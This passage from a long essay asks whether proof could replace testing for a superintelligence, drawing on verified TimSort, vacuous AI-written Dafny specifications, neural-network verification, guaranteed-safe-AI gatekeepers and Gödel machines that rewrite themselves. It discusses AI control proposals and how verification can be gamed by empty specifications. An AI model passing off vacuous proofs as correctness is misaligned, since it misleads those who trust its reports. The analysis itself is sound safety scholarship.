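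The sorting algorithm TimSort divides the data into stretches that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths, and merges neighbouring stretches. Each length is supposed to exceed the sum of the next two. This rule keeps the list short, and the programmers relied on it when they decided how much space to reserve. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the rule breaks. Suppose the list is 120, 80, 25, 20 and the program adds 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges 25 and 20 into 45, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks the last three numbers and stops, because 80 exceeds 45 + 30. But 120 does not exceed 80 + 45. Errors like this can accumulate until the list outgrows its space. On a specially constructed array of 67,108,864 items, Java's version needed 41 places, had 40, and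 crashed.

Users had already run into a symptom, and after an earlier bug report Java's developers had raised one of the limits from 19 places to 24, believing this fixed the problem. The attempted proof explained the fault that testing had revealed. Python's developers then adopted the correction that de Gouw and colleagues had proved, while Java's developers chose to adjust the numbers again. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found a mistake in the new numbers while working out on paper how long the method could take.

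The proof of the corrected program shows that TimSort always finishes and never crashes in this way. Nobody had shown that the output is sorted, and the postcondition for the whole method is "true", which any output satisfies. The proof is still useful because the verifier separately requires that the method ends normally, and proving that took more than 500 lines of specification for the method's inner parts.

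### Proofs of almost nothing

A proof can also be empty because its specification is always true. In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin observed that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it, even a program running on real hardware. This refutes Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible, but such a proof gives no reason to trust an aircraft that runs the program.

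AI systems now produce large numbers of accepted proofs, and some of them come close to Ladkin's example. In the vericoding benchmark described earlier, people chose the specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model writes the specification as well as the program. They rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a translator turns them into Python. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of 164 simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the 1,640.

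Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. The verifier had confirmed that these programs finish and do not, for example, read past the end of an array, but it had proved nothing about their results. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. On two harder sets of problems, that share was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

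These numbers are not evidence that the model cheated, because the instructions, which the researchers copied from the original system, included a sample program without a postcondition, and the model imitated it. Some programs outside the 1.9 per cent are specified too, since, as Vempaty and colleagues warn, a postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Most of the programs also worked, and on the easiest set about 93 per cent passed the basic tests. But the tests were the reason to trust them, and anyone who took "99.1 per cent verified" to mean correct would have been badly misled.

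The researchers' own system rejects any proof whose postconditions do not refer to the specification, but the specification itself can still be bad. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification demands only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet that specification, yet it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) failed tests that the system had not seen. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed. Vempaty and colleagues add that faults in the translation or the tests may have caused some of these failures.

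They also checked specifications directly, by turning each postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed this check and the accompanying ones. The method resembles the seL4 project's tests of its verified code. In both cases, the proof replaces much of the testing of the program, and people test the specification instead.

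### What can be proved about a neural network

Nobody writes a full specification for a trained neural network, whose behaviour comes from weights adjusted in training. Researchers therefore try to prove narrower properties, usually local robustness. If a network correctly labels a picture as a stop sign, it is robust at that picture when it gives the same label to every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small number ε.

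A tiny network shows how such proofs work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier first calculates that each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. This only proves that the sum lies between 0 and 2, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first unit gives 0 and the output is again at most 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but a network with n such units can need up to 2^n cases.

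Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network. They still proved properties of 300-unit networks built to advise pilots on avoiding collisions. One property limited the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Verifiers have improved greatly since then. α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with splitting, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition has included an image network with more than 100 million weights.

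The properties proved about neural networks have remained narrow, however. A proof that a network is robust at one picture of a stop sign does not cover a photograph taken from a different angle. Language models have far more weights, which slows verification, but faster verifiers would not remove the main difficulty, which is that nobody has a formula for whether an answer is true or harmless. Someone might prove that a model's answer stays the same when a user misspells a word, and still not know whether the answer is true or harmless.

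Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small language-model-style networks to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof was to run the network on every possible input, which is exhaustive testing. Shorter proofs required an understanding of how the weights produced the answer, and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network had. Premise 4, that reasoning takes less computation than running, therefore held only when the researchers understood the network and accepted a weaker guarantee.

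### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues brought together several proposals for extending proof to powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a certain kind of accident stays below one in a million.

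In a plan that Dalrymple developed for the British research agency ARIA, a "gatekeeper" checks what a powerful AI proposes and lets it act only if there is a proof that the proposal is safe. This doesn't necessarily require proving anything about the AI's weights. It extends the previous section's idea, demanding a proof with each answer, to actions in the physical world. The plan also addresses the two gaps explicitly by putting what people want into a safety specification and what the world is like into a world model, where critics can inspect both.

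Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce anything harmful. A proof that a new sequence is harmless would need a model of what it does in a human body, and biologists can't model even one human cell accurately enough. He also doubted that anyone could measure the present state of the world well enough to know that the proof's starting conditions hold.

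Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by requiring less of the machine. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list needs no model of the body, and an ordinary correctness proof would cover most of its software. But someone has to choose the approved sequences, and biologists make such choices largely by experiment. Dickson's criticism is therefore strongest when an AI is supposed to do something new. It is much easier to guarantee that an AI will stay within known limits, and that may be enough for many safety purposes.

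### How much a superintelligence could repair

The best reply open to rhollerith is that these are failures by the humans who wrote the specifications, and that a superintelligence would write better ones and build systems it could analyse down to the last instruction.

A better specifier would avoid most of the faults in the examples. It would require a program that finds the largest number in a list to return a member of the list that no other member exceeds, and it would base the proof on the machine's real arithmetic. It would also verify the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs because nobody had proved anything about it, although nothing made a proof impossible. A superintelligence writing software for its own use would also usually know what it wanted. But De Millo and colleagues' point about independence would still apply, because a reasoner that misunderstands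 a problem can put the same mistake into both the program and the specification.

Programs for other people are harder to specify, because no amount of skill at proof reveals which of 3,000 pay rates a railway wants to keep, or which quirks of a service its customers depend on. A superintelligence could learn much of this by reading documents and asking people. But people often discover what they want only when they see what a program does, and showing them a sample run is a test, even if the program provably meets its specification. The superintelligence could skip such tests only if it could predict people's reactions well enough.

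It is an open question whether a superintelligence could do without networks that nobody can analyse. It might find programs that recognise faces equally well and have an intelligible structure, if such programs exist. Or it might come to understand the networks' weights, as Gross and colleagues did on a very small scale, but neither achievement would supply a definition of a face.

Proofs will still depend on assumptions about hardware, but many programs can share the same assumptions. If engineers have established that a processor behaves as its description states, a million verified programs can rely on that work without hardware tests of their own. This supports the weaker form of the obsolescence claim, that tests would be rare compared with designs. The argument applies less to physical products, because individual copies can have defects. A proof about a chip's design can't show whether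 a speck of dust has ruined a particular chip, so chip makers test the chips they produce as well as verifying the design.

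## Predicting what a system will do without simulating it

In the thread under *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell objected that no general program can predict an arbitrary program's output while being simpler and faster than that program. If this limit applied to everything a superintelligence might want to know, premise 4, that reasoning about a system takes fewer resources than running it, would be false. Rhollerith accepted the limit but relied on premise 1, that few properties matter, to avoid it.

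### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the result behind Cannell's claim, the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. One problem that shows this is deciding whether a given program M, run on an input of n symbols, outputs "yes" within n³ steps. We can find out by running M and counting the steps. Suppose there were also a predictor K that always answers correctly in at most n³/2 steps.

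1. Someone could use K to write a contrary program, D. It takes the text of any program and uses K to find out whether that program outputs "yes" in time when given its own text. D then outputs the opposite.
2. D needs K's time plus a little more to copy the text. If the text is long enough, D finishes within the limit, and its author can lengthen it with comments.
3. Now give D its own text. If K's output is "yes", D outputs "no", so K was wrong. If K's output is "no", D outputs "yes" in time, so K was wrong again.

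So K can't exist. This is Turing's halting argument with a time limit added. A slower K could be right, because D would then output its "yes" too late to count. Running M with a step counter takes only modestly longer than the limit, so no general method can be much faster than running the program.

The theorem is about a single yes-or-no answer, so premise 1 is not enough to avoid it. For arbitrary programs, one bit of the output can be as hard to predict as all of it. Rhollerith's better defence is that designers don't choose arbitrary programs. The argument shows only that K fails on D, a program built around a copy of K to defeat it, and not that K fails on an ordinary program such as one that adds up lists.

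### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that don't

Whether a particular useful computation has a shortcut is a separate question, which mathematicians have usually found much harder to settle. Two sums computed from a square grid of n × n numbers are a good example. Each term is a product of n numbers, one from each row, with no two in the same column. The *permanent* is the sum of all such products, and the *determinant* is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half of them. For a 100 × 100 grid, both sums have about 10^158 terms. A method that first-year students learn finds the determinant with fewer than a million multiplications, but the best known methods for the permanent need about 2^100 steps, or 10^30.

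In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released another later that day. The proofs show that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of operations that grows only as a fixed power of n, so no machine can find one, however intelligent it is. They don't rule out methods much faster than 2^n. But the result supports Cannell more strongly than the contrary program does, because the permanent is a natural quantity that nobody designed to be difficult.

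The permanent is easier to approximate than to compute exactly if none of the numbers in the grid is negative. A randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2004 estimates it to any chosen accuracy, in a time that grows only as a power of n.

Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This matters for premise 4 because proofs are easy to check and often hard to find. If P equals NP, and the algorithm for solving such problems is fast in practice, a machine could quickly find any proof of reasonable length that exists. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents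 that had made no progress toward an answer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) also treated a solution as hypothetical. The time hierarchy theorem holds whether or not P equals NP.

### Computational irreducibility

Cannell also applied his limit to physical systems, for which Stephen Wolfram has made the best-known argument. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through every step. A lone planet circling a star is reducible, since astronomers can calculate its position in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between.

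Wolfram studied *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules produce rows that soon stop changing or start to repeat, while others produce rows that look random or mix order and disorder.

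Part of the theory is proven. Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 can imitate any computer if given the right starting row, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can do so efficiently. The time hierarchy theorem therefore applies to rule 110, so no method can be drastically faster than running it and still be right for every starting row. Taken literally, "no faster" is too strong, because anyone can save some time by tabulating what short stretches of cells do over several steps and then moving several steps at a time.

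The rest is conjecture. Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most of the complicated-looking rules are irreducible. He also suggested that complex systems are so hard to model because of irreducible processes in nature. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld examined all 256 rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and knew of a proof of irreducibility only for rule 110. Nobody has proved that the air around a wing is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, so Cannell's "no free lunch" for physical systems was a reasonable guess, not a theorem.

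### Following a program without its exact values

For programs, there is a systematic way to learn a property without computing the output. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 under the name *abstract interpretation*. An analyser steps through the program but replaces each exact value with a rough description, such as "even" or "positive". Take this program:

```
x := 1
repeat as often as the user likes:
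    read a whole number k
    x := x + 2*k
print 100 / x
```

The program will fail if x is ever 0 at the last line. Testers could try inputs for years without ruling that out, but an analyser that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even can do it in a moment. At the start x is odd, and each pass adds twice a whole number, which is always even. Odd plus even is odd, so x is still odd after each pass. Zero is even, so x is never 0, whatever the input and however many passes the program makes.

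The description has to suit the question. An analyser that tracked only signs couldn't rule out 0 here, because when k is negative, the signs alone allow x to be negative, zero or positive. If the program added 3\*k instead, x could be odd or even, and the odd-even analyser would have to raise an alarm. In ordinary arithmetic this would be a false alarm, since x would always leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and so couldn't be 0. On a real machine with 64-bit numbers, the alarm would be correct. If the user enters 6,148,914,691,236,517,205, three times that number wraps round to −1, and x becomes 0. The odd-even argument for the original program still holds when numbers wrap, because wrapping changes a number only by multiples of 2^64, which are even.

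Because of Rice's theorem, every fully automatic analyser that never misses a fault must raise some false alarms. The alarms can still be few enough for practical use. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser built by Patrick Cousot and colleagues, proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines of C, contains no errors such as division by zero. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer.

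Cannell could fairly have called this a kind of simulation, because the analyser works through the program step by step. But one pass over approximate values covers every possible run of the program and produces a proof.

### Predicting at a coarser scale

Physicists had long done something similar with matter. An office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) notes. Yet anyone with a thermometer and a table of gas properties can work out the pressure. To find out whether irreducible systems in general allow such predictions, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a coarser version of each of the 256 rules.

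They grouped the cells into blocks of N. To find out how a block develops, they ran the rule for N steps on every possible row of three blocks. They then sorted the block patterns into a smaller set of labels and discarded the remaining detail. The labels give a usable coarse rule only if blocks with the same labels always lead to blocks with the same label. If A is the original rule, B the coarse rule and C the labelling, then for every starting row s

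C(A^(N·t)(s)) = B^t(C(s)).

Running the original rule for N·t steps and then labelling the result gives the same row as labelling the starting row and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, and didn't know whether more computing power would have helped. Their most interesting success was rule 146, which produces rows that look random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks follow rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, so stretches of 1s shrink from both ends. The coarse rule can be predicted without simulation, because a block is 1 after t coarse steps exactly when the 2t + 1 blocks centred on it were all 1 at the start.

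This prediction is always right, but it gives very little information. From a random starting row, the chance that a given block is solid is 1 in 512 after one coarse step and about 1 in 10^19 after ten. The forecast is "not solid" almost everywhere, and the labels don't capture the rest of the complicated pattern, which continues at a smaller scale.

The result for rule 110 is weaker still. Its only predictable coarse version depends on the fact that the pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. If that pattern is labelled 1 and everything else 0, the forecast for every later row is 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this coarse behaviour as trivial, though it shows that an irreducible system can have predictable features. They could also build a better example artificially, by giving each cell two independent parts and running rule 110 on one and rule 128 on the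 other. Someone who cares only about the second part can then predict it easily.

So premise 1 needs a qualification. The few things a superintelligence wants to know about a system must depend on one another, and not on the discarded detail. Pressure meets this condition, but the next digit in a computer's memory usually doesn't. Israeli and Goldenfeld also had to run the rules on thousands of small cases to find their shortcuts, although a coarse rule, once found, saves work on every later prediction.

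### Estimates before the computation finishes

Sometimes a computation has no known shortcut, but a good estimate of its result would be useful now. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such estimates, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, in the sense that they are all true whenever 1 + 1 = 2 is true. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must already be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

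*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. While trading goes on, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner must trade at its own prices with every trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast. It meets the standard, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

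If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, for example, a trader could buy one share every day and, once the theorem was proved, make a sure profit of 50 cents on each new share. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either. A trader who buys a share in each, for 20 and 30 cents, has spent 50 cents on a pair worth at least a dollar. To prevent such profits, the prices must eventually reflect every pattern that a fast strategy could exploit.

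Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also proved that any logical inductor is calibrated, so that in the long run, about 30 per cent of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 30 per cent are true. If a fast method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to their halting, often long before anyone could have run them. If the distant digits of π really are hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to each digit being a 7.

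Rhollerith guessed in 2010 that a superintelligence would have techniques that involve neither proving what a system will do nor running it. The algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues is a mathematical model of one such technique, but they call it impractical because it wastes computing power and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. It also learns from results that the slow process has already worked out, so somebody still has to do some of the computations. And although 10 per cent is the right probability for the digit, it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the digit is.

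Good estimates can even be a reason to test. Suppose a superintelligence is 99.9 per cent sure that a program works, a failure would cost 1,000 dollars, and a test that would reveal the fault costs one cent. Skipping the test saves a cent but loses a dollar on average. The superintelligence would have to be more than 99.999 per cent sure for skipping the test to save money. Many software tests are this cheap, and for them premise 4 requires a reasoner that can become almost certain for less than a cent.

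### The thread's own examples

Rhollerith wanted to know that a chess program plays legally and plays well. The rules of chess are an exact specification, so legal play is a good candidate for proof. Playing well is much harder to prove. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, when chess is extended to larger boards, the time needed to determine who can force a win grows exponentially with board size. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, so it doesn't depend on P versus NP. The result doesn't apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board, but nobody knows how to calculate perfect play there either. Chess programmers test whether a change has made a program stronger by having it play thousands of games.

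Cannell wanted a copy of a rival's program in order to predict its moves. A copy would help most against an opponent of similar strength. Today's chess programs beat every human without modeling any of them, because they search for moves that are good against any reply. A superintelligence would have little use for a perfect simulation of an opponent it already beats.

Premise 1 is clearly right for the aircraft at 20,000 feet, because the designer wants the lift, the drag and a few other numbers, not the path of each eddy. Following every eddy over a whole airliner would take a grid of several thousand trillion points, by the usual estimate, so engineers already use equations for the average flow. But solving those equations numerically is still simulation, and the equations contain constants that came from experiments. Nobody knows how to deduce the lift of an arbitrary shape in turbulent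 air directly from the laws of motion. A superintelligence might find better averages and run far smaller simulations, but it might still need to run some.

The processor is the example that best supports rhollerith. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) that they had dropped the usual simulation-based testing for the part of a new chip that carries out instructions and relied mainly on proof. That was a year before Cannell told rhollerith that chip designers have to simulate. The work took about twenty person-years. It covered whether the results were correct, but not how fast the chip would run customers' software. Speed depends on what that software does, and designers generally estimate it by simulating the chip on samples of the software.

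Someone who wants a picture of a particular scene has to run the rendering program to compute millions of dots of colour. This is consistent with the obsolescence claim, because the program is being run for its output. The program's developer wants to know that it doesn't crash and that its pictures look right to people. An analyser like Astrée can check for crashes. Whether the pictures look right depends on human eyes, and so far the only reliable way to find out has been to make some pictures and look at them.

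### Learned models of weather and proteins

Since 2010, another option has been to train a neural network to imitate a simulation. Engineers call such a network a *surrogate model*. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a weather model that produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. On most measures, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, which takes hours on a supercomputer.

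GraphCast still relies on simulation. It forecasts the weather in six-hour steps, so it is itself a simulation, only with much larger steps than a physical model uses. It was trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather, which meteorologists had produced by fitting a physical simulation to millions of measurements. The estimate of the present weather that it starts from also came from the same kind of physical model.

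AlphaFold, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence without simulating the folding. Simulating every atom of a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold would require about a trillion steps, and AlphaFold computes none of them. It gives the final shape but not how the protein reaches it, which is enough for most users and fits premise 1 well. Instead of a simulation, it relies on what it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. By 2022 its developers had used it to predict more than 200 million structures, over a thousand for every one measured.

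That ratio is good evidence for the weaker versions of the obsolescence claim, in which tests become rare compared with the things people learn about, but poor evidence that a reasoner can do without tests from the beginning. Surrogates are also less reliable outside the range of their data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a weather model on records from which they had removed every strong tropical cyclone, and it badly underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, having learned from those in other basins. So a surrogate can generalize from one place to another, but this one could not generalize from weak storms to very strong ones. A physical simulation has a better chance of doing so, because the same equations apply to weak and strong storms.

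### Would a superintelligence run copies of minds?

Cannell thought minds were a special case because an accurate simulation of one can leave out only so much detail. Someone who understands a computer's design can predict what it will do from its software and data, without simulating its molecules. A model with less detail than that gives only vague statistics, and a model with all of it is another copy of the software. Cannell expected the same of the brain. Once researchers understood its algorithms, they could ignore the molecules, but a simulation that predicted a person accurately would be a working copy of that person's mind.

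He also expected future intelligences to use their computing power unevenly. Simulating every gust of wind would be a waste, he wrote, since small random events mostly average out. Human brains would get the most detail, because so much of what happens later depends on them. On his view, saving computing power would therefore not reduce the number of simulated minds much. He told rhollerith that if he had a perfect simulation of rhollerith, he could try out millions of possible posts on it and find the one that would persuade the real rhollerith.

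Rhollerith expected agents to use causal models of one another instead. A causal model represents a few features of an agent and what affects them. For example, a model in which a red light makes a driver stop can predict the effect of changing the light without representing anything else about the driver. Similarly, anyone who knew that Rhollerith treated a lack of votes and replies as a sign of low interest could have predicted his departure from the discussion without a copy of his brain.

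Such a model would not have predicted his exact words, and finding the most persuasive post out of millions might require that much detail. But a superintelligence would probably settle for a post that works. It also couldn't predict its equals by running full copies of them. If two agents tried this on each other, each copy would have to contain a copy of the agent running it, and so on without end. An opponent that can find out what has been predicted about it, and then do something else, is a real-life version of the contrary program D. Perfect simulation works only on minds much smaller than the simulator's, which are also the least dangerous to it.

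The number of simulated minds in the future depends on whether causal models can replace simulations. Cannell's argument that his readers live in a simulation assumed that every powerful intelligence will simulate worlds like ours simply by thinking. If causal models are nearly always good enough, the argument loses its main support. Somebody might still create simulated people for their own sake, but Cannell said his argument didn't depend on such motives.

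Other commenters had different objections to the argument. One denied that a simulation of a conscious being is conscious. Another pointed out that anyone with more computing power can use it to study more complex beings, and compared Cannell to a bacterium arguing that the universe must be full of detailed simulations of bacteria. Cannell replied that he expected future intelligences to simulate slices of the whole universe, with humans as a small part.

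Another commenter wanted the first powerful AI to avoid such simulations until it could establish that running them was right. He defended Yudkowsky's proposed test for computations that are certainly not persons. Cannell thought the test useless because infinitely many things aren't persons, and nobody could list them all. He also expected competition to eliminate any intelligence that limited itself this way.

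The objection about lists is mistaken, since the test would work like the odd-even analyser. That analyser clears the programs it can show never divide by zero and flags the rest, including some harmless ones, so it needs no list of all the safe programs. A test for persons could likewise clear simple causal models and refuse anything doubtful. But the odd-even analyser works because everyone knows exactly what zero is. Cannell and the commenter argued at length about whether being a person depends on intelligence, language or conscious experience, and never agreed on a definition precise enough to program.

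## Rewriting oneself only after a proof

Programmers can find and repair a fault in a chess program. A system that rewrites its own code takes a bigger risk, because the faulty new version may be the one that has to detect the fault and decide whether to repair it. Some theorists therefore thought that self-modification, more than any other kind of engineering, should rely on deductive proof.

Yudkowsky (2006) made this case in the draft of a chapter on AI and global risk that was published in 2008. Like rhollerith later, he answered Rice's theorem by pointing out that engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Chip makers also proved designs correct, he wrote, but in 2006 this took both people and programs, because people are too likely to miss an error in a proof of ten billion steps, and programs needed people to guide their search through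 exponentially many possible proofs. He argued that an AI that could both guide the search and reliably check the steps could prove its own rewrites correct, and might then keep its goals through a very large number of them.

### Small risks over many rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has a chance p of a fatal mistake, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The chance of surviving n rewrites is then (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 rewrites, that is about 37 per cent if p = 0.001 and about 99.9 per cent if p = 0.000001. But Yudkowsky sometimes spoke of a billion rewrites, and the chance of surviving that many with p = 0.000001 is about 1 in 10^434. For a 99 per cent chance, p would have to be about 1 in 100 billion.

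Nobody could establish a number like that by simple trials. To be 95 per cent sure that a rewriting method fails fatally less than once in 100 billion uses, a tester would have to watch about 300 billion rewrites without a fatal failure. Those rewrites would also have to resemble the later ones, which is unlikely if the system keeps getting smarter.

Yudkowsky set out the argument most explicitly in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing a paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff in 2013. He wanted to keep the rewrites from having separate chances of failing, though he denied that he was after absolute safety. Proofs make this possible because, if the axioms are true, every rewrite proved from them is safe. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the axioms contain a fatal mistake, and the proofs are otherwise perfect. The first rewrite is then as risky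 as in the example with p = 0.001, but the chance of surviving all 1,000 is 99.9 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the risks are independent and never shrink. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 and so on with each rewrite, the total risk never gets much above 1 per cent, however many rewrites there are. One participant in the online debate found it implausible that the chances would fall like this, and absurd to suppose that anyone could know they would. Better programmers make fewer mistakes, but they also attempt harder changes. Many mistakes also aren't fatal. A system that keeps its old version running alongside the new one can revert to it, so the formula should count only mistakes that also prevent it from reverting.

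A critic of the argument pointed out that probability theory offers another way to combine the risks of successive rewrites. Give the system a score between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for a catastrophe it can't recover from. If no rewrite ever lowers the expected score, the chance of never reaching 0 is at least as high as the current score. (The score can't exceed 1, so its average can't exceed the chance that it is above 0.) A system with a score of 0.95 could then go on rewriting itself forever with at least a 95 per cent chance of survival, even if individual rewrites carried some risk. This is correct, but as another participant replied, it mostly restates the goal. It provides no way to find such a score or to make sure that a rewrite doesn't lower it.

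So the argument is a good reason to worry about any method whose errors are independent, but a weaker reason to think that only proof is good enough. Yudkowsky recommended something like proof only for certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development. He meant changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals, made inside a computer chip, where events are almost completely predictable.

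### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had a different reason for wanting proofs. Suppose a machine's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its whole life. Testing how well a program does at this takes a whole life, so the machine could test one program and would then have no time left to use the result. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that compares such programs by proof. It works like this:

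1. *The solver.* Part of the machine's initial software deals with the outside world. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one.
2. *The axioms.* The software also contains formal statements about the machine's situation. Some describe the hardware, by stating how each instruction changes the memory. Others describe the initial software itself, which involves no vicious circle, since a program can contain enough information to print its own text. The rest cover the costs of actions, the rules of probability, what the environment may do, and the goal. The goal is a *utility function*, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.
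3. *The proof searcher.* While the solver works, a second program looks for proofs. It does this by running many small programs, each of which builds a proof and proposes a piece of code that would rewrite the machine. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so they can't produce an invalid one.
4. *The target theorem.* The search succeeds when it arrives at a theorem of the form

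   u(switch at time t) > u(keep searching at time t),

   where u is the utility. In words, running the proposed code at time t has a higher expected utility than leaving the software alone.
5. *The switch.* If time t hasn't passed yet, the machine waits for it and then runs the proposed code. This may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

The target theorem compares switching now with leaving the software alone, in which case the search continues and might find a much better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better must therefore account for all those later rewrites, which makes the method less short-sighted than it looks. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent.

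The machine only needs to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's simplest example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to carry out. In another, an agent has an empty fridge and half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave for the supermarket now, before working out the best route.

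Searching for the proof takes most of the computation. The searcher tries all possible proof-building programs and gives the shorter ones more time. If the programming language has 64 instructions and the shortest program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, the search can take around 64^20, or 10^36, times as long as running that one program. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classed such a search as optimal in theory and infeasible in practice. But Schmidhuber's design can start with any proof searcher, and the language models described earlier found most of the proofs in a benchmark within fifty calls. Search time is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2003 or 2015, and deciding what the axioms should be is the harder problem.

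### Where the machine's knowledge comes from

*2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's survey of the history of AI, says that the machine starts with axioms about its hardware and software plus "whatever is known" about the environment. What is known about the environment doesn't come from a proof, so somebody must have observed it or guessed it.

Schmidhuber describes a robot that burns a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. If its designers include an axiom that depots never run dry, the robot may find one depot and then prove that it should delete the code that looks for others, because that code only wastes fuel. The proof is correct and the rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms, but the axiom is false, so the robot uses up the depot and stops.

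Weaker axioms would avoid this. The designers could assume only that the environment follows some computable pattern, which rules out almost nothing. But the less the axioms rule out, the fewer rewrites the machine can prove useful, because almost any change does harm in some of the environments that remain possible. Assigning probabilities to the environments would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the designers would still have to choose each environment's initial probability.

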